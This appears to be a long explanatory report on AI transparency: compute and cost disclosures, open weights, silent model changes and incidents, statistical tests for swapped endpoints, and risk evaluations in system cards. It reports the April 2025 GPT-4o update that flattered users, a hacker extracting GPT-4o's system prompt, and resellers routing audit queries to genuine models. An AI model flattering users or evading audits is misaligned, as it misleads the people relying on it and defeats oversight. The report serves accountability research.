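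All of the 13 companies except IBM, Writer and Meta disclosed none of the main information on environmental impact. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions from its data centres' local electricity grids, but gave the total as zero after counting its renewable energy purchases. Both figures may be correct under their own accounting rules, but they give readers very different impressions of the training run.

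### IBM's and Writer's numbers

IBM and Writer are also the only companies that told the index what their models cost.

| | IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | Writer, Palmyra X5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, final run | 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute including experiments | 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for the whole Granite 3.0 family | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Energy, final run | 757 MWh | 140 MWh |
| Water, final run | 2.1 million litres | 0.03 million litres |
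| Total cost | $10 million | $7–8 million |
| Breakdown of cost | $4 million data processing, $2 million searching for good training settings, $2 million final pre-training run, $2 million post-training and its experiments | About $6 million compute, $1.5 million research and development |

Wan and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that IBM and Writer divided their spending very differently. IBM put 40% into data, 40% into experiments and 20% into the final training run, while Writer put nothing into data, 20% into experiments and 80% into the final run.

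Writer's cost breakdown is hard to reconcile with its other answers. By its own figures, the final run used only 4% of all the compute behind Palmyra X5, so experiments should have cost far more than training. The 340,000 chip-hours it reports for that run also imply an oddly high speed, about five times IBM's FLOP per chip-hour and 99% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. That speed would be believable if Writer used only H100s and trained at lower precision, where they can run about twice as fast. But it described the chips as 512 H100s in one answer and as a mixture of H100s and older, slower A100s in another. Even at that speed, the full 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 8.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $19 million at the $2.25 an hour that IBM assumed, more than twice Writer's total.

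Writer may have had cheaper chips, counted its experiments generously, or made a mistake, and the public can't tell which. But the contradiction is visible only because Writer published specific numbers. Nobody could have run these checks on OpenAI or Anthropic, which scored zero.

The environmental figures depend heavily on each company's assumptions. Writer's Palmyra X5 took twice as much compute as IBM's Granite but supposedly less than a fifth of the energy, partly because Writer assumed 0.4 kilowatts per chip, including the data centre's overhead, while IBM assumed 0.91. For water, IBM used 2.83 litres per kilowatt-hour, measured at its own data centre, while Writer took 0.2 litres from published research and called the result a lower bound. The difference between their water figures therefore comes mostly from assumptions and is a poor guide for customers who want to save water.

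### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a technical report on its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure covered the official training of V3 but not earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

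The $5.6 million figure became widely known a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators misread it as the whole cost of matching the leading American models, and some cited it as the cost of R1. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion. Investors had other reasons to worry, including how good R1 was, so the misreading doesn't explain the entire fall.

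Judging by IBM's and Writer's disclosures, a final-run figure can leave out most of the total. IBM's total cost was five times that of its final pre-training run, and Writer's total compute was 25 times that of its final run. The same multiples would give totals of $28 million or $139 million for DeepSeek's V3. Companies differ too much for either number to be an estimate of what DeepSeek spent, but the range shows that a true figure for the final run is compatible with very different totals. IBM's own $10 million figure also has limits, because the company calculated it from chip-hours at a market price and apparently left out its researchers' pay.

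DeepSeek's disclosure does well on most of this report's five questions. It was public and specific, and it came out with the model. Outsiders could check that the chip-hours were plausible for a model of that size, though they could not verify DeepSeek's count. People acted on the disclosure, but they repeated the cost figure without the sentence that explained it. A developer could make this less likely by giving the cost of experiments beside the cost of the final run, as the index asks companies to do for compute. Readers could then quote both figures and would have a reason to ask why they differ.

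### Is compute a trade secret?

OpenAI listed the training compute of every version of GPT-3 in its 2020 paper on the model. But in its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld compute, hardware and model size, citing competition and safety. Wan and colleagues likewise suggest that companies that invest heavily in compute may deliberately withhold information about it because they see it as a competitive advantage.

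Developers have some reason to keep training compute secret. A competitor who knows the figure and can make a good guess about the training data can estimate the model's approximate size, and so what it costs to run. GPT-5 is probably the best example in favor of secrecy. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, competitors would have learned that post-training was the better investment.

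But rival developers probably worked out GPT-5's training compute anyway. Epoch published its explanation within two months of the model's release, using public information, and rivals employ people who know far more about training than outside analysts can. A rival that knows the figure must still learn how to get good results from the compute, which is the expensive part. Meta published an exact number for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of its day, with no obvious damage to its business, although a company that gives away the model itself has less to protect.

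Developers have a reasonable case for keeping a precise compute figure secret at launch. The case is weak for a rounded figure, and weaker still a year later, when the competition has moved on. The index accepts a figure rounded to one significant digit, such as "about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP", which would tell forecasters a great deal while giving rivals little they couldn't estimate themselves.

The EU's AI Office is entitled to more information about training compute than the public gets. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, or as soon as it knows the model will reach it. The provider must also keep technical documentation covering the compute used, the training time, the number of parameters and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. Officials must protect any trade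 secrets in it. The public summary of training content has no field for compute.

A regulator with these documents can apply the threshold without relying on Epoch's estimates, so the law can work even if developers don't publish their compute figures. Forecasters, investors and electricity planners still have to rely on outside estimates. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but readers couldn't work out a model's training compute from it. The Commission can add a model for reasons other than compute, and a model just over the threshold would be listed in the same way as one trained with fifty times as much compute.

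## Open weights: what a downloadable model reveals and what it leaves out

When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model itself rather than only a system card's description of it. But most of the FMTI's upstream questions concern how the developer made the model.

DeepSeek released V4, one of the strongest open-weights models of 2026, on 24 April. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) says that the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Nobody has to take the company's word for this, because anyone who downloads the files can count the parameters. The files also let an outsider establish:

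- **Architecture.** The model won't run unless the files and the accompanying code specify its layers and how they connect.
- **Behaviour on any test.** An outsider can ask questions the developer never tried, as often as she likes.
- **Response to further training.** She can measure how much training it takes to teach the model a new skill or to stop it refusing harmful requests.
- **Internal representations.** She can read the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and alter them to see how the answer changes.

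The files leave out the training data, the code that processed it, the developer's own risk tests, and the versions the developer discarded. Hardware also limits who can run the model. Even at half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro's weights take up 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip. Most people will use a copy that a company hosts, and they have to trust that company about which version it is running.

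### Measuring what a model memorised

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues needed model weights for *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this throughout each book. The probability for each passage is the product of the 50 individual token probabilities, so a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6%, on average, to have an even chance of reproducing it.

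Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages that made up 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, each with a probability of at least 50%. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data, the figure was 0.13%.

A paid interface usually returns only the model's text and perhaps the probabilities of a few likely tokens. An outsider might get a closed model to reproduce a passage from a book, but she couldn't calculate how likely the model was to produce each passage. With the weights, she can calculate this and get strong evidence that a developer trained on a famous text, although the model may have learned it from quotations and unauthorised copies. The method is much less useful to a novelist with a modest readership. Models memorise very little of most books they train on, so a memorisation figure as low as Kadrey's doesn't show that the developer left the book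 out.

### Open weights and open source

Developers often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes a related practice, "openwashing", in which developers release models under restrictive licences and market them as open source. Several organisations have tried to settle what "open source" should mean.

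In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. To make that possible, a developer has to release more than the weights. The definition also requires the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

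The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* does not require developers to release all of their training data, because law and ethics can prevent them from sharing some of it. A hospital's patient records are one example. Developers must still fully describe the data they can't share, list every public dataset and say where to get it. That list would help a copyright holder far more than the EU summaries do, though the copyright holder would have only a description of the data that can't be shared.

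The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three tiers, according to *MusGO* (2025), which presents a similar scheme for music-generating models. The lowest tier, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and documents such as a technical report and evaluation results. Open Tooling adds the code for training and testing, and Open Science adds the datasets and intermediate versions of the model. A developer can therefore get some credit for a partial release, which isn't possible under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

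Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index, which rates each part of a release separately. It grew out of a 2023 project called Opening Up ChatGPT, which its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), describe as the first global openness index for models trained to follow instructions. Neither the index nor the Open Source Initiative's definition requires tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer could satisfy both without checking whether its model helps people build weapons.

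### OLMo and DeepSeek V4 side by side

The rows of the European Open Source AI Index show how much two "open" releases can differ. The middle column below summarises the index's April 2026 entry for OLMo, which comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. The last column applies the index's questions to the model card for DeepSeek V4. It is not an official grade, because the newest DeepSeek model in the index in August 2026 was V3.2. DeepSeek's technical report may answer some of the questions more fully.

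| What the index looks for | OLMo 3.1 32B | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the base model (the model before post-training) | Released and documented | Two categories, "Public Data" and "Licensed Data" |
| Data for post-training | Released | Question-and-answer pairs from DeepSeek's researchers, a few possibly based on user input |
| Base model weights | Released | Not mentioned separately |
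| Final model weights | Released | Released |
| Training code | Released | "Code" released, but the card doesn't say which |
| Documentation of the code | Detailed | A link to instructions for running the model |
| Architecture and training hardware | Detailed | Detailed on the model's design, nothing on training hardware |
| Preprint | Yes | Yes, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Yes, from before this version's release | None mentioned |
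| Model card | Yes | Yes |
| Datasheet describing the data | Yes | None in the card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT |

The two releases are about equally good for someone who only wants to run, adapt or resell a model, since both licences allow all three. They differ in data and training code, which matter to a copyright holder or to a researcher checking how the model came to behave as it does.

Ai2 also releases material from the training process. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the team behind the models, lists training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. Researchers can use these to find out when a model acquired an ability, which they cannot do with the final weights alone.

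Apertus, the Swiss public project, does about as well. Its European Open Source AI Index entry links to the training data and to lists of websites that block crawlers in robots.txt. The cook with the recipe website could look up her address in those lists and then search the data for her pages. In DeepSeek's card, the company says it used "publicly available information on the internet", which is too vague for her to check whether her pages were included.

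But V4-Pro has 50 times as many parameters as OLMo. A business that wants the most capable model it can download will probably have to accept one with undocumented training data.

The hosting company Baseten writes that DeepSeek trained V4 on "over 32 trillion tokens", which is too vague to show whether V4-Pro exceeds the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. By the usual formula, 32 trillion tokens would put the model's pre-training at 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and about 34 trillion would put it above. An outsider can't settle the question by downloading the weights.

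### How open developers scored

Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI had a flagship model with open weights, and they averaged 50 points against 35 for the other eight. Most of that lead comes from IBM, without which the open developers average 39. DeepSeek, the median open developer with 32 points, scored lower than five of the eight closed developers, though only slightly lower than OpenAI.

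Wan and colleagues divide the open developers into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which they consider the most prominent open developers, average 30. All five did well on basic information about the model, much of which comes with the download, while six of the eight closed developers scored nothing there. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned one point out of five on the properties of their training data, for disclosing how much data they used, and AI21 Labs earned none. Only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model.

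The results on risks are worse. The five indicators cover which risks the developer considered, whether it tested for them before release, whether it published the results on time, whether others can repeat the tests, and which outsiders took part.

| Open developer | Points for risks, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| Meta | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed, each got three. The imbalance is not new. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) examined 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023. Developers had released the weights and the code for running the model for roughly half of them, but had mostly withheld the code and data for safety evaluations.

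IBM scores high on the FMTI, but its Granite 4.0 is only three places above DeepSeek V3.2 in the European index's August 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open. The FMTI covers different versions of the models, but the main reason for the discrepancy is probably that a company can earn FMTI points by answering questions, whereas the European index is based mostly on material that people can download.

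### Risk tests in the 2026 releases

V4's model card covers the model's design, licence, intended uses and data, but includes no risk tests or safety results. According to its publication date, it came out three days after the model. That was quicker than for V3.2, which DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek dates that model's card 17 April 2026, four and a half months later, although an "updated" date of 6 January suggests that an earlier version existed.

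DeepSeek did report hacking ability that September, in the technical report for a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). But it presented the results as an achievement, claiming a "new state of the art among open-source models" on cybersecurity tasks while acknowledging that the best closed models were still ahead. A developer with a safety framework would compare the same scores with a risk threshold.

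Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The company reported that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had rated below its "High" risk level. The results are self-reported, but the test addressed the right question, which is what the model could do after strangers retrain it. Testing how often the released model refuses harmful requests provides little evidence about that.

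Outside evaluators supplied some of the missing information in 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated V4-Pro in the month of its release and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. It also tested Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weights model for such attacks in June. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu AI, but was missing from METR's list of companies with published safety frameworks.

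CAISI has a stake in its finding that these three models, all from Chinese companies, lag behind. Its listed duties include representing American interests abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, so readers have some reason to question the finding. But because the weights are open, a laboratory in Beijing or Zurich that doubts the result can download the same models and run its own tests. Few outsiders could do that with an unreleased version of a closed model.

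Outside evaluators who depend on the public download can start testing only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. They also can't find out whether the developer ran the same tests earlier and released the model despite a bad result.

### Are the weights enough?

Many people who use open models are content with the weights alone. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found that its members care more about usefulness and control than about formal definitions of openness. They accept that they could never afford to retrain a large model, so the full training code and data would have little practical use for them.

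Readers of a system card have to trust the developer's test results, but anyone with the weights can run the tests themselves. They can check directly whether a model writes good Portuguese or leaks private data, and their answer will be more reliable than a company's statement. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this reasoning. It exempts developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level from some documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, but it still requires them to provide a summary of the training data.

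*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that weights alone do not ensure transparency, reproducibility or accountability. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) called DeepSeek's earlier models "at best 'open weights'" because the company kept the training data and crucial parts of the training process private.

Undisclosed training data matters even to people who will never retrain a model, because it makes test scores harder to interpret. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash got 90.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Outsiders can download the model and reproduce the score, but they can't tell whether the model saw the questions in training. With OLMo, they could search the training data for them. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing new questions that no model has seen, so Liesenfeld (2025) goes too far in arguing that true performance evaluation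 is impossible without documented data. But the argument is fair for well-known public tests, which are the ones developers usually advertise.

Also, the forum's members chose open models because they wanted to run them, so we can't tell from their answer what the novelist needs. And people can benefit from published data without using it themselves. Very few could afford to rebuild OLMo, but a single researcher who finds test questions in its training data can warn everyone who relies on its score on that test.

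### The misuse objection

Some people object to open weights because attackers could misuse them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block harmful requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. After it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and use it in private, and nobody can recall the copies.

Supporters of open weights reply that a model's risk should be judged against what an attacker already has, including other open models, search engines and closed models with imperfect safeguards. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, judging that it might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models without substantially advancing them. Open models also help people defend against attacks, because they can test their own software without sending it to another company.

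This answer works well for a single release that adds little, but less well for a series of them, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Kimi K3 could pass such a comparison as long as it was only somewhat better than GLM-5.2, and its successor will be held to the same limit relative to Kimi K3. A developer could avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed risk threshold.

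The objection applies to the weights but not to most other disclosures. Writer scored 72 on the FMTI without releasing the weights of its flagship, and DeepSeek could publish a summary of its risk tests without making V4 more dangerous. A developer that releases open weights can't take them back, so it has more reason than a closed developer to publish those tests before release.

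## Model versions: knowing which model is being served

Most people use a model on a company's servers rather than downloading it, and the company can change the model without changing the name users see. A test result published under that name may then describe a different model from the one users get.

### One name, several models

Programmers reach hosted models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In OpenAI's API, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" was a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o, while "gpt-4o" was an alias that OpenAI could move to a newer snapshot. A business that wants stable answers can request the snapshot, but someone using ChatGPT can't. Things other than the snapshot may also change while the model's name stays the same.

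| What can change | How it works |
|---|---|
| Routing | The service picks a model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasons for longer. |
| Fallback | Another model takes over when the usual one is unavailable or the user reaches a limit. ChatGPT users who had used up their GPT-5 allowance got a smaller "mini" version. |
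| Quantization | The provider stores the weights as less precise numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. |
| System prompt | The developer rewrites the instructions the model receives before the user's question. |
| Reasoning effort | The developer changes how long the model works on a problem before it answers. |
| Safeguards | Anthropic sells one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. |

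Any of these can make a product perform differently from its published results. A firm might choose Claude 4 to handle customer complaints because of its score on Tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks. But as Stanford CRFM notes, Anthropic got those scores with extra instructions telling Claude to make better use of its reasoning. The firm could use the same snapshot without those instructions and get worse results. Risk tests have the same problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and a reader could learn little about Mythos 5.1 from a refusal rate measured on Fable 5.1.

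### Change logs and retirement notices

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, all 13 companies got the point for publishing a change log. Six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not disclose a versioning protocol, the rules for naming versions and withdrawing old ones. Wan and colleagues warn that these companies' customers may struggle to understand what changed in a new model or confirm that they are using the right version. Customers of DeepSeek and Meta can at least download the weights and keep a fixed copy. The index also covers whether companies disclose the quantization of the models they serve. Based on the other figures in the paper, about seven of the 13 appear to do so.

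OpenAI and Anthropic both have a starting point for a versioning protocol, and both publish notices when they retire a model. Two notices from 2025 show what customers learn from them.

| | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 preview | Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 14 April 2025 | 30 June 2025 |
| Removed from the API | 14 July 2025 | 5 January 2026 |
| Notice given | Three months | Six months |
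| Suggested replacement | GPT-4.1 | A newer Opus model |
| How the replacement's answers differ | Not stated | Not stated |

Opus 3 customers got twice as long to switch as GPT-4.5 customers, though OpenAI had labelled GPT-4.5 a preview, and Anthropic's general promise is only 60 days' notice. Customers of both companies had to find out for themselves whether the replacement did their work equally well. Businesses also want to know whether their version will stay unchanged until the retirement date, which they can't learn from a retirement notice.

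### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

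Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users after the release. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Someone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT every day that week could have used the old model, the update, the update with a new system prompt, and the old model again.

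OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the detailed account on 2 May. Willison (2025) found the short statement "relatively thin" but compared the detailed account to a good report on a service outage.

The release note of 25 April had contained even less detail. OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would save memories more sensibly, solve scientific problems better and be more proactive in conversation, but did not mention the new training signal. In its later account, the company admitted that its release notes contained too little information and that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and block launches over behaviour such as flattery even if other tests looked good.

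In 2025, OpenAI also received the index's point for having a change log. The index scored o3 rather than GPT-4o, but checking only whether a log exists would not have revealed this problem for either model.

Another OpenAI document, the Model Spec, was more useful to outsiders. It sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the Spec, models should not flatter users, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback. Because OpenAI had published this standard, critics could show that the update broke the company's own rules, not just that they disliked it.

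### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The faults caused trouble for customers that summer, even though there was no new version of the model.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began on 4 September |
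| Out-of-place words appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| The most probable next word sometimes went missing | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Claude could therefore have got worse for one customer but not for another,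 even though both were using the same snapshot.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling their reports from the usual variation in feedback and started investigating only late that month. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults occurred.

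Anthropic opened an incident in early September and explained two of the faults on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025). By then the routing fault was five weeks old. The notice gave dates and named models, but described the affected share only as "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It did not mention the misplaced words, which Anthropic had dealt with a week earlier. Anthropic did not publish the figures of 16% and 30% until 17 September. It also disclosed then that the rollout of the routing fix on its own platform had continued until as late as 16 September, although the notice had called that fault resolved.

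Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to tell customers sooner. It also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The report contains enough embarrassing detail to make this claim credible, but it is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the servers to check it.

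### Claude Code, spring 2026

Complaints about Claude returned in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected this time, and the trouble came from three changes to Claude Code and two related products:

- **4 March to 7 April:** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits had made the program appear frozen.
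- **26 March to 10 April:** Claude was supposed to discard its old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a fault, it did so at every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- **16 to 20 April:** A new line in the system prompt told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

The system prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing. In a later, broader set of tests, it lowered scores on one test by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. As in 2025, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. The company published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

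Anthropic disclosed the lower reasoning effort at the time in a message inside the program, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, but enough of them complained about the results that Anthropic reversed the decision. The company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. But its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent answers at medium effort, so the statement is true only if the product's default settings don't count as part of the model.

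Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions. The name "Opus 4.6" was accurate throughout, so a customer who checked only the model's name would have found nothing wrong.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

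Outsiders were trying to detect such changes before either company published these accounts. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

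Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without being able to do the mathematics in either case. The programming score fell largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the original researchers counted such answers as failures even if the code inside was correct.

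The objection is right about ability, but a business that fed GPT-4's code directly into another program would still have found its product broken in June. That customer needs to know that the answers changed, whether or not the model became less capable.

A more direct method is to compare system prompts. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed in 2025 to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt both during the flattery episode and after the rollback, and then compared the two texts. If the model repeats its instructions accurately, this method can reveal a cause that no score would identify, but it can't detect a change in the weights.

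### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

An endpoint is an address to which programs send requests for a particular model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question of whether two endpoints serve the same model into a statistical test. It needs no correct answers, only samples of text from each. In their main simulations, the test worked as follows:

1. Choose 25 prompts, such as unfinished passages from Wikipedia, and collect about ten completions of each from a reference model and ten from the endpoint.
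2. Compare the completions of the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the reference sample to the average for pairs within the endpoint's sample, then subtract twice the average for pairs that mix the two.
4. Check how often two samples from the reference model alone would produce a result this large. If they would do so less than 5% of the time, conclude that the endpoint differs.

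Suppose two completions from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 15. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If both sources served the same model, the result would be close to zero.

With ten completions per prompt, the test detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI text) 77.4% of the time. It detected further training more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps. It also detected every swap to a different model, except swaps within Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. It was weak at distinguishing weights stored at half precision from the full-precision originals.

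In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. They accepted either full or half precision as genuine and used a stricter 1% threshold. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. On the Wikipedia prompts, one Perplexity endpoint's output differed from that of Meta's model about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any technique that alters a model's answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so an ordinary customer could afford one.

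One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company, and anyone can repeat the test with the published code.

A failed test doesn't show why an endpoint differs or whether its answers are worse. On programming tasks, the measured distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. The test also needs a trustworthy reference. A customer using a closed model can save sample answers on the day she adopts it and compare later answers with them, but she can't find out whether the first ones matched the version in the launch announcement. Developers could help by publishing a large set of sample answers with each snapshot.

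Faults that affect few requests would also be hard to catch. At its initial rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's routing fault would have affected about two of the 250 completions in a typical audit.

Later audits also test for deliberate fraud. *Shadow APIs* are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and their owners can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined Gao and colleagues' test with a method that identifies models by their answers. At one reseller, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from the official endpoints on both mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the answers they sampled.

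*KBF* (2026) presents a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 endpoints from eight families of models, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. In simulations where a reseller substituted a cheaper model for only some requests, the test detected 95% of cases once the share of substituted requests reached 15%, but less frequent substitution is more likely to go undetected.

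Some resellers might also recognise an audit. If auditors use unusual questions, a dishonest provider can send those to the real model and everything else to the cheap one, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Auditors can make this harder by using questions that look like ordinary traffic.

Providers could in principle attach a cryptographic proof to each answer showing that they ran the promised model. But this would require their cooperation, and the proofs are slow to compute. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

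## Risk evaluations: what system cards let a reader check

System cards provide most of what outsiders learn about the dangerous abilities of AI models, such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. To accept a developer's conclusion, a reader has to accept each of five steps: the developer ran a test, got a result, compared it with a risk threshold, chose safeguards to match, and decided to release the model. A weakness in any one step undermines the decision.

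### Biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's cards

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the conclusion about chemical and biological weapons relies heavily on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier model and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher of two thresholds. To follow the reasoning, a reader has to open Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. The figures below are therefore for Mythos 5.1, not Opus 5.5.

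Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon like this.

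| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Human experts average 0.221 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by DNA suppliers | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | "Low concern" starts at 10 of 10 |
| Usefulness as rated by biology experts, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's |
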